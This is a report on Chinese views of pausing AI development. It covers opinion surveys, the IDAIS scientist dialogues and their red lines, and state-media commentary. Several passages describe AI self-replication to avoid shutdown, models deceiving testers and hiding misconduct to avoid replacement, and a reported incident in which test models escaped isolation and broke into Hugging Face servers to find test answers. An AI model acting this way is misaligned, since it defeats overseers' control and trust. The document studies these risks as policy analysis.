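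Recent surveys cover related subjects. For *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), the pollster Ipsos surveyed 1,000 people in China, one of nine countries included, about military AI and weapons that kill without human control. *Beyond Risk Reduction*, a study of trust in AI in China, measured perceived risk through concerns such as job loss, privacy, biased algorithms and ethics.

Most polls ask whether AI does more good than harm, and Chinese respondents give some of the most favourable answers in the world. Xinhua's *Why do Chinese take a more optimistic view of AI?* (2026) cites a survey in which 69% thought the benefits outweighed the risks. The state agency suggested that practical benefits, stronger legal safeguards and a society accustomed to rapid change might explain the result. By contrast, Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reported an October poll by the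 Associated Press and the research organisation NORC.

Experience of rapid change may also make people anxious about AI. *China's Last Bus*, a 2026 essay in Asterisk, cites Stanford University's finding that more than 85% of Chinese respondents consider AI more beneficial than harmful. It connects such answers to the mass layoffs of the 1990s, in which more than 24 million workers in state enterprises had lost their jobs by the end of 1999. According to the essay, many Chinese people learned from the layoffs that economic change is unstoppable and that the only protection is to adapt before others do. People who think this way may call AI beneficial because they fear that missing it would ruin them. The essay also cites a poll in which 95% of respondents were willing to accept AI, while 49% expected it to replace jobs.

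The essay contrasts the American belief that people can still steer or stop AI with the experience of Chinese workers in the 1990s, who had no such choice. That experience may lead people to doubt a pause for reasons that have little to do with enthusiasm for AI. This could explain why 167 people thought in 2023 that a pause would have no effect, though nobody has tested the connection directly.

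### Rules are popular, but which rules?

In both Chinese polls that asked about a pause, support for regulation was far higher than support for a pause. Among the students, 85% supported regulation and 35% supported a pause, a gap of 50 points. Rethink Priorities found a gap of only 19 points among American adults, with 70% for federal regulation and 51% for a pause. The much larger Chinese gap would need some further explanation, because people everywhere find it easier to endorse regulation in general than a specific measure with drawbacks.

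Political caution could explain some of it. Corvino and Li asked whether "the Chinese government" should regulate AI, and the students had to give their WeChat IDs to receive a payment of 3 to 20 yuan. Corvino and Li acknowledge that respondents may have given the answer they thought the state wanted. A reader of *Survey* on the Effective Altruism Forum asked how often Chinese respondents say the government should regulate anything at all, and was told that none of the Chinese polls the pair had looked through included such a question. Without that baseline, the 85% figure is hard to interpret. However, the anonymous 2023 survey produced an even higher figure, which suggests that fear of identification was not the main cause.

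Neither question described a rule that would slow development. The 2023 wording applied to models in use, so a developer could comply by attaching a governance framework to a finished model and then train a larger one. Zeng's team inferred that respondents saw frameworks as the way to solve the problem, but respondents did not have to choose between frameworks and a pause, and most supporters of a pause wanted both.

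In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) report a December 2025 survey of 14,239 adults in seven countries, including 2,036 in China. Each person compared nine pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI at work, in policing or in war, and had to choose one from each pair. The proposals varied at random in their purpose (protecting people from harm or strengthening innovation), in who would write the rules (governments or technology firms) and in whether the rules would be national or international. This let the researchers estimate how much each feature affected people's choices.

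Across all seven countries, a safety purpose raised a proposal's chance of being chosen by about 12 percentage points. In China the preference for safety was weaker and fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.072), although it was significant without the survey weights. Yet China had the highest average agreement that AI requires regulation, 5.59 on a seven-point scale. Chinese respondents also rated every proposal higher, which Lundgren and Tallberg attribute to habits in answering surveys, so China's top ranking is weak evidence of stronger support for regulation. More importantly, "regulation" in this experiment included measures to promote AI, so a person could strongly favour regulating AI and want the rules to speed it up.

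Chinese respondents had the strongest preference of any country surveyed for government over company rule-making, and they preferred national to international regulation. The preference for national regulation fits poorly with a pause, which would have to bind developers in several countries to work. In the 2024 student survey, 61% rejected the idea that AI would be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States. That seems to conflict with a preference for national regulation, but both results could be accurate because countries can cooperate without handing over authority.

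## The scientist dialogues and their red lines

The Chinese surveys found more support for rules than for a pause, but they did not describe any rule in detail. Chinese and Western scientists have tried to describe such rules in the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings that each end in a joint statement. Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University founded the series in 2023 with Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who, like Yao, has won the Turing Award. The Safe AI Forum, a non-profit that takes no money from AI laboratories, now runs the meetings.

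| Meeting | Hosts and partners | Signers at institutions in China |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford (Ditchley Park), October 2023 | Center for Human-Compatible AI, FAR AI, Ditchley Foundation | 4 |
| Beijing, 10–11 March 2024 | Safe AI Forum, Beijing Academy of AI | 13 |
| Venice, 5–8 September 2024 | Safe AI Forum, Berggruen Institute | 11 or 12 |
| Shanghai, 22–25 July 2025 | Safe AI Forum, Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, Shanghai AI Laboratory | 15 |
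| London, 17–19 April 2026 | Safe AI Forum, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | At least 2 |

The first four counts come from IDAIS signer lists and exclude Chinese researchers at foreign universities. The Venice figure depends on whether Ya-Qin Zhang is counted. He is missing from the IDAIS list, but *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, a page of the research group FAR.AI, marks him as a signer. For London, Tsinghua University names Yao and Zhang.

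The Chinese group also changed from meeting to meeting. The four at Oxford were Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang, Zeng Yi and HongJiang Zhang, chairman of the Beijing Academy of AI, a research institute. People from companies joined in Beijing, including Zhang Peng of Zhipu and Li Hang, head of research at ByteDance. In Shanghai, two signers came from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), an industry ministry research institute that helps set technical standards. Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, attended that meeting, which his laboratory co-hosted, but the only signers listed from the laboratory are two researchers.

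### Oxford and the Bletchley summit

The Oxford group released its statement on 31 October 2023, the day before the British government opened its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), from Russell's centre at Berkeley, gives the text in English and Chinese. The signers asked governments to make developers register any model above a set level of capability, including open-source copies. Governments would also monitor large data centres and have independent auditors examine frontier developers. Operators would have to immediately shut down any system that crossed a red line, along with every copy of it. The signers did not yet define the red lines.

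The English and Chinese versions differ in how strictly they would bind developers, which matters for a pause. In English, developers "should demonstrate to regulators' satisfaction" that their systems will not cross the lines, before deployment and, for the most advanced models, during training. In Chinese, they "must" prove this to obtain the regulator's approval, which is closer to a licence. Bengio and Russell took the licensing view in their own comments. Russell said that developers who could not show their systems were safe "cannot build or deploy their systems. Full stop." In their comments, Ya-Qin Zhang called for heavy investment in safety research and Yao for global cooperation, and neither mentioned stopping developers.

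Press reports that week described a statement by Chinese academics attending the Bletchley summit, including Yao. It called for compulsory registration and audits, instant shutdown procedures and spending 30% of research budgets on safety. This was almost certainly the Oxford statement, not a separate Chinese initiative. The press reports and the Oxford text both include a warning of an "existential risk to humanity" in the coming decades, and the Oxford text calls on developers to spend a third of their research budgets on safety, which a journalist could round to 30%. The reports also mention an international regulatory body, whereas the Oxford text calls only for an international coordination process.

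### The five Beijing red lines

The second IDAIS meeting produced the *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which names five red lines and says the list is incomplete.

- Autonomous replication or improvement: a system must be unable to replicate or upgrade itself unless it has "explicit human approval and assistance". Building a new system of similar or greater ability counts as well.
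- Power seeking: no system should act to increase its power and influence unduly. A plausible case is an agent that someone asks to cut a company's cloud bill and that gives itself control of the whole network.
- Assisting weapon development: no system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions.
- Cyberattacks: no system should be able to carry out, on its own, attacks that cause serious financial loss or equivalent harm.
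- Deception: no system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could or would cross the other four lines.

The World Economic Forum (2025), which cites the Beijing statement, separates red lines on how people use AI from red lines on what AI systems do by themselves. Most of the Beijing lines are of the second kind, and three of them concern what a system is *able* to do. A developer crosses one of those three as soon as training produces the ability, even if the model never uses it, so they limit development as well as use, though narrowly.

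The list uses words such as "unduly", "substantially" and "consistently", so testers must decide where the line falls. The signers asked for tests that would settle this before there was any real risk of crossing a line. Progress was slow, and in 2025 Ya-Qin Zhang was still calling for investment in research to define red lines, according to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. Brian Tse, who heads the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI and signed the Shanghai statement, proposed an international effort with the same aim.

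### What crossing a line would involve

Suppose a Chinese company has trained a new coding agent, and testers want to know whether it crosses the red line on replication. They put it on a closed network with two computers and ask it to keep a small website running. The first computer, which holds the model, is about to shut down for maintenance. If the agent copies itself to the second computer and gets the copy working, though nobody mentioned copying, it has crossed the red line under any interpretation.

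It is harder to judge an agent that does not copy itself unprompted in this test but carries out the whole procedure when a tester tells it to. The tester approved the copy but gave no help with it. The literal wording concerns ability, which the agent has with or without the instruction, so it has crossed the line too. The company would reply that its agent has never copied itself unasked and that its servers block access to the model files. The Beijing statement does not settle whether such safeguards count.

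Developers would do much of the testing, because the statement puts the burden of proof on them. They can meet it with experiments, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs. They would already have registered the training run with their government if it was above a threshold of computation or capability. The Oxford statement adds outside auditors to examine developers' claims. In the Beijing scheme, an international audit would check whether China's regulations met a global standard, without needing to examine each model.

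The Oxford statement would require operators to shut down the system and all its copies, while the Beijing statement would let governments restrict the distribution and operation of a dangerous model and would make a country's access to global markets depend on its rules. Both remedies work best while the company still holds the only copy. DeepSeek and Alibaba publish the weights of many of their models, the numbers anyone needs to run them. Nobody could find and delete every download, so these models would have to be tested before release.

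Some of this testing exists in China. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* describes a risk framework that the organization wrote with the Shanghai AI Laboratory in 2025. It sets red lines and earlier warning levels for risks including self-replication, uncontrolled AI research by AI, deception, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical threats. The laboratory then checked 18 leading models against them. Concordia AI also reported that Wei Kai of CAICT presented a safety benchmark in 2024 that he said would help assess red lines in AI development and use. He signed the Shanghai statement a year later. Neither test carries penalties. The framework is a guideline for developers, and a company that failed it would face no shutdown order from the laboratory.

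### Proof and verification in Venice and Shanghai

IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), from the Venice meeting, proposes early-warning thresholds, levels of capability at which a model may be close to a red line. Models below these thresholds would need only limited testing, but developers of models above them would have to submit a safety case, a quantitative analysis strong enough to convince the scientific community that the design is safe. The signers thought tests alone were insufficient because they give only a coarse picture of a model. States could also require independent experts to approve the safety case "prior to further training or deployment".

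Under this scheme, auditors within each country would first check a developer's claims, with access to its staff, systems and records. Later, states might check each other, including their declarations of large training runs, through independent audits, software records and mechanisms built into AI chips. An international body would coordinate registration and tripwires and could eventually enforce the rules through market access. Futurism criticised the statement for being vague about the dangers. That is fair if the statement is read alone, but it refers readers back to the Beijing lines.

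In Shanghai the signers asked for "Global Verifiable Red Lines", with an international body to coordinate standards and verification. They also asked for rigorous testing and monitoring by developers, and research on systems that are safe by design. Geoffrey Hinton, who had already signed the Beijing and Venice statements, took part on what was apparently his first visit to China, according to Concordia AI. The main change was in the evidence, because earlier statements had placed most of the danger in the future, while the Shanghai signers said that some systems already showed "the capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts".

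That comes close to the fifth Beijing line. Yet the Shanghai signers did not announce that any system had crossed it, and none of their three demands was to shut one down. They can defend this by pointing to the word "consistently" in the line, since a model that deceives its testers only now and then has not crossed it. The episode also shows how easily a red line can become a subject for further research just when it might apply.

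Checks between states are the least developed part. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) found that most of the specific research problems had received little or no work by early 2025. Verification is difficult because a government trying to cheat could enlist its chip designers, manufacturers, cloud companies and AI developers against the inspectors, and ordinary computer security does not prepare for this. Funders gave $4.1 million in 2024 for research on chips that could enforce agreed rules, and expected to give a further $2–10 million for related work. The Venice signers had asked for funding that would grow to a significant fraction of worldwide AI research spending.

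A Chinese version of the argument appears on the website of Fu Ying's centre at Tsinghua. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong wants scientists in China, the United States and elsewhere to decide together which capabilities to test and what evidence a developer must produce before deployment. Independent checks would have to protect model weights and trade secrets. Dong considers it naive to expect verification to remove politics, because somebody must still choose where to draw the red lines and whose test data to use.

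### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

In September 2025, during the UN General Assembly, two European-led civil society groups took the idea to governments with their *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which urges states to agree on international red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. The campaign's website gives examples, such as a ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons, but leaves the choice of red lines to scientists and diplomats.

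Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang, Zeng and Xue Lan signed the red-lines call as individuals. Four Chinese organisations also signed it: the Beijing Academy of AI, Zeng's Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, the Shanghai AI Research Institute and Zhipu. By contrast, no Chinese institution signed any of the three appeals. The campaign group PauseAI also signed the red-lines call, which it could do alongside Zhipu because the text doesn't require anyone to stop training. The organisers deliberately left out the word "extinction" because they expected it to drive away most of the heads of state and organisations they wanted.

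The call has made some diplomatic progress. *Appel mondial à établir des lignes rouges pour l’IA*, the campaign's French page, reports six workshops in five countries and contact with diplomats from more than twenty. It names official participants from Brazil, India, Japan, Britain and several other countries, but none from the Chinese or American governments. The campaign hoped that 2026 would end with a UN resolution inviting negotiations or a ministerial statement launching them. Either would be only the start of talks, whereas the call demands an enforced agreement by the end of 2026.

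### London and attacks by non-state actors

The fifth dialogue, at the Royal Society in April 2026, focused more narrowly on cyberattacks and biological misuse by non-state actors, including criminal groups, terrorists and lone individuals. Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) prints the statement in both languages. The signers expected people with minimal resources to gain some state-level cyberattack abilities within a year, and thought some damage was now likely. They mentioned loss of control only as a broader risk, for which the cyber threat should serve as a warning.

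The proposed remedies mostly concern who gets a model and when. Governments and developers would set thresholds of hacking ability that trigger testing and a delayed release, and would write them into a legal compact. Defenders would get early access to repair their systems before release. Developers of open-weight models would filter dangerous biological knowledge out of the training data, which would change what a model learns but would not slow the training of larger models.

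The London requests were much weaker than the Beijing red lines, even though the danger had grown. The London signers reported that some frontier systems could already find and exploit weaknesses in every major operating system and browser, and that AI gave people substantial help with virology procedures. Both findings approach lines that the Beijing signers had said no system should cross. The London signers asked for controlled access and temporary delay, whereas the Oxford text had demanded shutdown. They may have judged that the abilities were too widespread to prohibit, or that governments would accept only smaller steps.

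The signers' focus on criminal attackers also made agreement easier. A criminal who can shut down a hospital threatens both China and the United States, and neither government has to give up any weapons to oppose him. The statement gives the two countries a particular responsibility for coordination but sets no rule for attacks they carry out themselves. Its call to delay releases would probably affect Chinese companies more, because the signers considered delay especially important for open-weight models, which nobody can recall after release.

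### Red lines compared with a pause

The 2023 pause letter would have stopped every developer above the same threshold at once. A red line burdens industry less because it stops only a developer whose own model can do something prohibited.

The red lines are also harder to check from outside than a pause. Large training runs need many chips, buildings and electricity, so an inspector would at least know what signs of a secret run to look for. Finding a breach of the replication line requires access to the model and a good test. The deception line is harder still to check, because a model that crosses it can also pass the tests for the other four. A pause is cruder, but in principle easier to enforce between rivals who distrust each other.

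The dialogues endorsed stopping training in some circumstances. The Oxford text requires proof of safety while the most advanced models are in training. The Venice text says only that states "could" withhold permission for further training until experts approve the safety case. Its signers admit that nobody has yet developed the science needed to control AI that matches or surpasses human intelligence. If a state strictly required expert approval, no developer could produce a convincing safety case for such a system, and training would stop until the science existed. That would work much like the first condition of the 2025 superintelligence statement, so Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang were consistent in signing both.

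A strict version would also need a way to end. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that companies develop their current release conditions, which are necessary for safety, into conditions sufficient for relaxing an agreement's limits. Red-line tests can show that a model is too dangerous to continue with, but passing all five is not sufficient, because the model may still be dangerous in ways that nobody tested. The paper also proposes a survey of American and Chinese experts on AI risks and remedies, and predicts that it would now produce contradictory answers and no clear majority.

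### Does a ban on self-improvement limit development now?

When the Beijing group met in March 2024, AI systems that built their successors existed mostly in forecasts. In July 2025 Zheng Nanning, a computer scientist who had briefed the Politburo that April, told the main forum of the World AI Conference in Shanghai that AI was showing a capacity for self-improvement. According to Concordia AI, he warned that AI in charge of its own training could "exceed the boundaries of human forecasts and control". By 2026 employees of American companies were asking for ways to slow automated AI development, and Zhipu was pursuing models that take part in their own training.

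Whether the Beijing line restricts such work depends on the phrase "approval and assistance". If approval is enough, a company complies when a manager authorises a training run that AI designs, codes and evaluates. Read literally, the phrase also requires people to do some of the work. A company could then use AI to write part of the training code, but it would break the rule if it had a system able to build an equal or better successor from start to finish, even if the system did so only on a manager's orders. This reading would limit frontier development, and would restrict companies more as they handed more of the process to AI.

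Later versions of this red line are somewhat weaker. The example on the Global Call's website bans systems that can copy or significantly improve themselves "without explicit human authorization", but doesn't mention assistance. Almost any company could meet this condition by formally authorizing the copying or improvement.

Even the strict version would be difficult to enforce. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews in which researchers were divided over red lines for autonomous AI research. One difficulty was that self-improvement has no clear beginning, since an AI tool that makes ordinary software run faster also speeds up AI research a little. One participant said that the more concrete a red line is, the less it is connected to the runaway growth in intelligence that people fear. For example, a rule against a model editing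 its own weights is easy to test, but a model could comply and still design a separate, stronger model. The Beijing signers avoided that loophole by including new systems, but this made their rule vaguer.

Zhang Peng of Zhipu is in the most awkward position. On the strict reading, the red line he signed in 2024 would limit a direction his company has since taken. A sensible regulator might ask Zhipu to specify which training steps people will keep doing, and to seek permission before people stop doing any of them.

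### Who signed the appeals and the dialogue statements

Four of the fifteen people named on the appeals signed IDAIS statements. The table also includes Xue Lan and Fu Ying, two prominent participants with experience in or near government.

| Person | Appeals | IDAIS statements | Global Call for AI Red Lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andrew Yao | 2025 superintelligence statement | All five | Signed |
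| Ya-Qin Zhang | 2023 extinction-risk statement; 2025 superintelligence statement | All five, if FAR.AI is right about Venice | Signed |
| Zeng Yi | 2023 pause letter; 2023 extinction-risk statement | Oxford, Beijing, Venice | Signed |
| Zhang Peng | 2025 superintelligence statement | Beijing | His company signed |
| Xue Lan | None known | Beijing, Venice, Shanghai | Signed |
| Fu Ying | None known | Beijing, Venice, Shanghai | Not listed |

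The pause letter and the dialogues drew almost entirely different people. Of the nine Chinese names on the letter, only Zeng's appears on an IDAIS statement. The other eight were university lecturers and founders of small firms, not the sort of people the organisers invited. By contrast, all three known Chinese signers of the superintelligence statement had taken part in the dialogues, although that count could be missing less prominent signers with no connection to IDAIS.

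Twenty-five people at Chinese institutions signed at least one of the first four IDAIS statements, and 21 of them have no known signature on any of the three appeals for a pause or prohibition. They include HongJiang Zhang, who signed three of the statements, and Wei Kai of CAICT. Fu Ying and Xue Lan have similar records. People whose work depends on official trust repeatedly endorsed red lines, registration and audits, in English and Chinese, but nobody has found them endorsing a pause or a prohibition.

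Zeng's absence from the Shanghai list has no public explanation. He still supported red lines two months later, when he signed the Global Call.

### Statements that bind nobody

No government signed any of the five statements, and a company can ignore a statement its chief executive signed. The organisers also decide whom to invite, and people chosen partly for their interest in extreme risks are likely to agree about them. This may help explain why Toby Ord, an Oxford researcher who took part in the Beijing meeting, was struck by the remarkable agreement there, as Silicon UK reported.

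The organisers reply that the dialogues were never meant to bind anyone. In *International AI safety dialogues*, Guest, Aird and Heide (2023) drew on research into track II diplomacy, in which people without official authority discuss what governments cannot yet negotiate, and judged such meetings a promising way to reduce large-scale risks. Fynn Heide went on to run the Safe AI Forum, so this is the organisers' view of their own work. Noema, a magazine of the institute that co-hosted the Venice meeting, compared that meeting with the 1955 manifesto against nuclear war by Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein and the scientists' conferences that followed. The comparison suggests how long such influence can take, but it cannot show that the dialogues will have any, because people seldom choose petitions that had no effect as precedents.

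After the Venice dialogue, Ya-Qin Zhang said in *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024) that many governments, "including China", had used the dialogues' statements as a reference for their policies and regulations. He was in a position to know, but he is a founder of the series and named no regulation. A Chinese rule that borrowed wording from the Beijing statement, or a drafter who acknowledged using it, would be better evidence.

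The dialogues gave scientists access to officials. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024) reports that participants in Beijing presented their proposal to senior Chinese officials and company heads the next day, and that the officials were enthusiastic. It does not name the officials. The scientists again met officials and executives in Shanghai, and some of those names are public. Hinton, Yao and others met Chen Jining, the city's Party secretary and a member of the Politburo, and Hinton later met a vice minister of science. Chen spoke of "coordinating development with safety", a phrase Chinese officials also use when no foreign scientists are present. Concordia AI, whose chief executive signed the Shanghai statement, acknowledges that the official summaries do not identify which risks the parties discussed.

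The Shanghai AI Laboratory's framework is the best sign that the dialogues had a practical effect. It covers most of the subjects on the Beijing list, and the laboratory's researchers had signed the Venice statement before the framework appeared. But it also resembles the safety frameworks of Western companies, which the laboratory could have copied without attending any dialogue.

The Beijing statement calls on AI developers to invest at least a third of their AI research budgets in safety, which they could do without a treaty, inspectors or further research. Zhang Peng and Li Hang signed it while holding senior posts at Zhipu and ByteDance respectively, and either company could publish the share it spends on safety.

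## How Chinese state media treated the calls

Chinese state newspapers and Party journals discussed slowing AI several times between 2023 and 2026. The earliest articles were the most favourable to a pause, and they appeared in English.

### English-language articles in spring 2023

CGTN, the international arm of China's state television, covered the 2023 pause letter by reporting its critics' objections. On 2 April, CGTN's *AI experts disown Musk-backed GPT pause campaign citing their research* (2023) retold a Reuters report about four researchers who objected after the letter cited their work. Margaret Mitchell, a former head of ethical AI research at Google, thought it unclear what "more powerful than GPT4" meant. She also accused the Future of Life Institute of setting priorities that ignored the harm AI was already doing. Shiri Dori-Hacohen of the University of Connecticut argued that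 AI could worsen threats such as nuclear war long before it reached human-level intelligence. The article included a defence by the institute's president, Max Tegmark, but no opinion from CGTN's staff. It quoted nobody from China, so it is poor evidence of what anyone in Beijing thought of a pause.

A day later, China Daily's unsigned column *Press pause to ensure AI benefits humanity* (2023) supported the letter. It said it was time to press "a suspension button" for giant AI systems, and called this the only way to keep high-tech systems from becoming uncontrollable. It also noted that more than 2,000 professionals and scholars had signed a set of AI principles in 2017, and that other bodies had since issued over 100 similar documents, which seems to imply that principles alone had not been enough.

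According to the caption of the photograph above the column, however, leading Chinese technology companies had said the previous Thursday that they did not want a pause or slowdown in GPT-4 technology, and had promised more work on responsible AI. The columnist did not address their position. The piece appeared in Opinion Line, which is separate from the paper's editorials, so it was not a statement of the leadership's position.

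Ten days after that, *Science and Technology Daily* published Gong (2023), *Out-of-control AI Race Could Threaten Humanity*, on its English opinion page. Gong admitted that the letter "isn't perfect" but considered its spirit correct. OpenAI had written that "at some point" the most advanced developers might need to agree to limit how fast the computation used for new models grows, and Gong replied that this point had arrived. Such a limit is closer to the pacing proposals of 2026 than to the six-month halt in the letter. Gong's examples of harm were mostly everyday ones, such as students cheating with ChatGPT and criminals using it for phishing, and the commentary ended with a call for laws and regulations.

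Neither writer asked a Chinese company to do anything. Gong did not mention China and quoted only Western critics and supporters. Foreign readers would have learned from both articles that Chinese newspapers sympathised with the letter, but few Chinese officials would have formed their views from them.

In July 2025 the global edition of *China Daily* also published a guest column by the Australian computer scientist Toby Walsh, who was sceptical of the companies' motives. In *Will artificial intelligence outsmart humankind?*, Walsh (2025) observed that Sam Altman had warned of AI's dangers for a decade and had much to gain from talking up what the technology could do.

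### The *People's Daily* interview on superintelligence

The most important text in favour of going slower was an interview with Zeng Yi in *People's Daily*, the Party's main newspaper. It appeared on page 7 on 9 January 2026, eleven weeks after the release of the 2025 superintelligence statement, under the title *为何全球关注超级人工智能* ("Why the world is paying attention to superintelligence"). Peng Fei, one of the paper's commentators, asked the questions. The *Global Times* website reposted the interview.

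Peng opened by telling readers that since October a statement calling for a delay in developing superintelligence had gathered signatures from many scientists and well-known people in politics and business, and he asked why. His verb, *zanhuan*, means to postpone for the time being, which is milder than the "prohibition" in the original statement. He did not mention that any Chinese scientists had signed.

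Zeng replied that general AI is a tool with broad uses, while superintelligence would be close to a living thing. He said it would develop its own consciousness, and people would struggle to understand or control many of its actions. He said people had signed because of this fear of the unknown. He did not say whether he supported the ban.

Peng then raised the usual argument for optimism, that earlier technological revolutions also caused disruption but left society better off as the technology matured and governance caught up. Zeng answered that earlier tools are not a fair comparison because none could have had an independent understanding that exceeded humans'. He said that even a small mismatch between a superintelligence's goals and human values could grow into a catastrophe as its abilities amplified the error. He also doubted that training on human feedback, the current method, would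 work on a superintelligence.

Five weeks later *China Daily* published excerpts in English as *Superintelligence development* (2026), with cuts that changed the emphasis. The article dropped Peng's questions and ran Zeng's answers together as an essay, and it appeared in print the next day.

| Passage | Chinese original, January | English excerpts, February |
|---|---|---|
| Headline | Why the world is paying attention to superintelligence | "Better slow than sorry" |
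| The 2025 statement | A call to put off development | A call for temporary "prohibition", in quotation marks |
| Present-day models | They deceive people to avoid replacement and hide misconduct when they notice a test | Cut |
| Main danger | Failed alignment and loss of control, made likelier by human misbehaviour in training data | Catastrophe from small mismatches in goals; the rest cut |
| Status of safety | The "first principle" of development | The "first priority" |
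| Who is racing | Some developed countries have "the accelerator to the floor" (Peng's question) | Cut |
| Who is responsible | All sovereign states, especially developed countries with advanced technology | Countries with advanced AI technologies |
| Conclusion | Better to slow the pace slightly | Better "to slow down a bit" |

The call for restraint in the Chinese version is directed mainly at other countries. China's government classes China as a developing country, so a reader who saw that "developed countries" were speeding up AI development would think first of the United States. The English version refers to countries with advanced AI technologies, which foreign readers could reasonably take to include China. It therefore spreads responsibility more evenly, and its headline makes a stronger case for slowing down. But it leaves out the most concrete reason to slow down, the findings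 that existing models deceive their testers.

Zeng did not name a Chinese developer in the interview or propose a rule for one. Zeng wanted an international institution with the power to act, and recommended the Chinese government's existing initiatives to the rest of the world. Slowing "slightly" to make safety solid is much less than a prohibition. *China Daily* ran the text in a section for articles from other newspapers, with a disclaimer that the views were not necessarily its own.

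Still, the interview meets the strictest conditions for this kind of evidence because it is in Chinese, appeared in the highest-ranking newspaper, and has a guest arguing for a slower pace in response to a staff commentator's friendly questions. Peng could have presented the statement as an American manoeuvre but did not. The interview shows that in January 2026 the paper's editors considered the subject fit for officials to read about, but not that the leadership agreed.

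### Warnings about danger without a call to slow down

Other Party publications in 2026 emphasized speed. In May, *Qiushi* published *准确把握人工智能发展前沿与竞争格局* ("Accurately grasping the AI frontier and the competitive landscape") by Yu Xiaohui, president of CAICT, the industry ministry's research institute. Yu restated Xi's view that accelerating AI is a strategic question for China (Yu, 2026).

In June *Red Flag Manuscripts*, a journal published by the *Qiushi* organisation, printed three guest essays on what people need as AI grows stronger. In the first (Qiushi, *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么*, 2026), Yang Jianlei described AI as a tool of production with no consciousness, values of its own or moral responsibility. He rejected the picture of AI as mysterious "digital life" and listed panic about machines replacing humans among the misconceptions that could lead to strategic misjudgement. Zeng had told *People's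 Daily* nearly the opposite, describing superintelligence as almost alive. The two were partly talking about different things, since Yang described today's statistical models and Zeng a future system, but Yang did not allow for a later stage at which his description would stop being true.

Xi was due to open the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July, and the official press ran articles on governance ahead of it. Huan Yu Ping (2026), a pen name that *People's Daily* uses for international commentary, wrote on 14 July that AI's risks were becoming more prominent by the day and that governance had never been so urgently needed. Huan Yu Ping asked how humanity could keep AI under its control, and opposed both "small circles" that exclude other countries and technological barriers that hold back their development. The column contrasted "oil thinking", which treats data and computing power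 as scarce goods to hoard, with "water-flow thinking", which treats AI as something to share. A day later *Qiushi* published a commentary by Wen Ping (2026), another pen name, titled *让技术永远成为人的工具* ("Let technology forever remain a tool of humans").

The fullest discussion of loss of control that month followed an accident in mid-July, when researchers were testing how well two OpenAI models, one of them unreleased, could exploit security flaws. The researchers had loosened the models' safety limits but kept them off the internet. The models broke out of their isolated environment, inferred that the platform Hugging Face might hold material about the test, and broke into its servers. In *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who takes the blame for AI's possible loss of control?"), on the *Qiushi* website, Zhong (2026) compared the models to a pupil who leaves the exam room and searches the teacher's desk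 for the answers.

Zhong's argument was more careful than the headline. Zhong argued that an AI system can do harm without malice. If it pursues one goal and has enough tools, it can combine hundreds or thousands of small operations in ways its designers never imagined, so checking that each thing it writes is safe does not guarantee that the whole result is safe. Zhong cited Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance of complete loss of control, and Yann LeCun's reply that people who fear an AI takeover are projecting human behaviour onto machines, and sided with those who see a real risk.

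Zhong wrote, however, that the answer was "by no means" to refuse to develop or use AI, and that governance should speed up while development continued. He or she asked leading AI companies worldwide to be prudent in research and add guardrails, and called for clear limits on what AI agents may decide and records that let people trace their actions. Zhong criticized American policy for paying too little attention to safety and European policy for regulating so strictly that innovation suffers, and objected to countries stretching the idea of national security to cover AI. The commentary appeared on the journal's website, which carries less weight than the journal itself, but there is little doubt that Zhong accepted the danger without accepting the case for stopping.

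In August the Jiangsu provincial Party journal *Qunzhong* had academics write on the subject. In its *作答人工智能发展的时代之问* (2026), Tang Shiqi, dean of international studies at Peking University, wrote that AI already surpassed the strongest human brains in logical reasoning, and asked whether humans could remain masters of the world. He thought AI would learn from how people treat each other, and expected relations between people and AI to be complicated and dangerous until human relations improved. He doubted that people should simply fix AI's path in advance, a view that is hard to reconcile with any prohibition.

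A week later *People's Daily* built a column on a line from Xi's conference speech. Its title, *让人工智能这匹千里马跑得又快又稳* (2026), means "Let the fine steed of AI run both fast and steadily". Zeng had assumed in January that safety might require giving up some speed. Xi called for both speed and steadiness, so an editor who received an article after July arguing for a slower pace would have had to consider whether it contradicted him.

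### The *Global Times* before and after Amodei's essay

In September the *Global Times* treated two warnings from the same American company very differently within four days. On 10 September it reported that three Anthropic researchers feared AI could escape control and destroy humanity within the decade, but noted that they did not describe the threat as imminent. The paper took the story from Axios, and the website of *Guangming Daily*, a central Party newspaper, reposted it under a headline about a "doomsday warning". Cowhig (2026) translated the article into English in a blog post, *2026: US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings*.

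Amodei published his essay on pacing two days later. Besides calling for slower development, he asked Washington to stop sales of powerful AI chips and chip-making equipment to China, and to act against smuggling and Chinese companies' remote use of foreign data centres. On 14 September the *Global Times* reported the commerce ministry's condemnation of the essay and the views of three Chinese experts. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) describes that report and a separate commentary attacking America's "tech right" that the newspaper circulated on WeChat.

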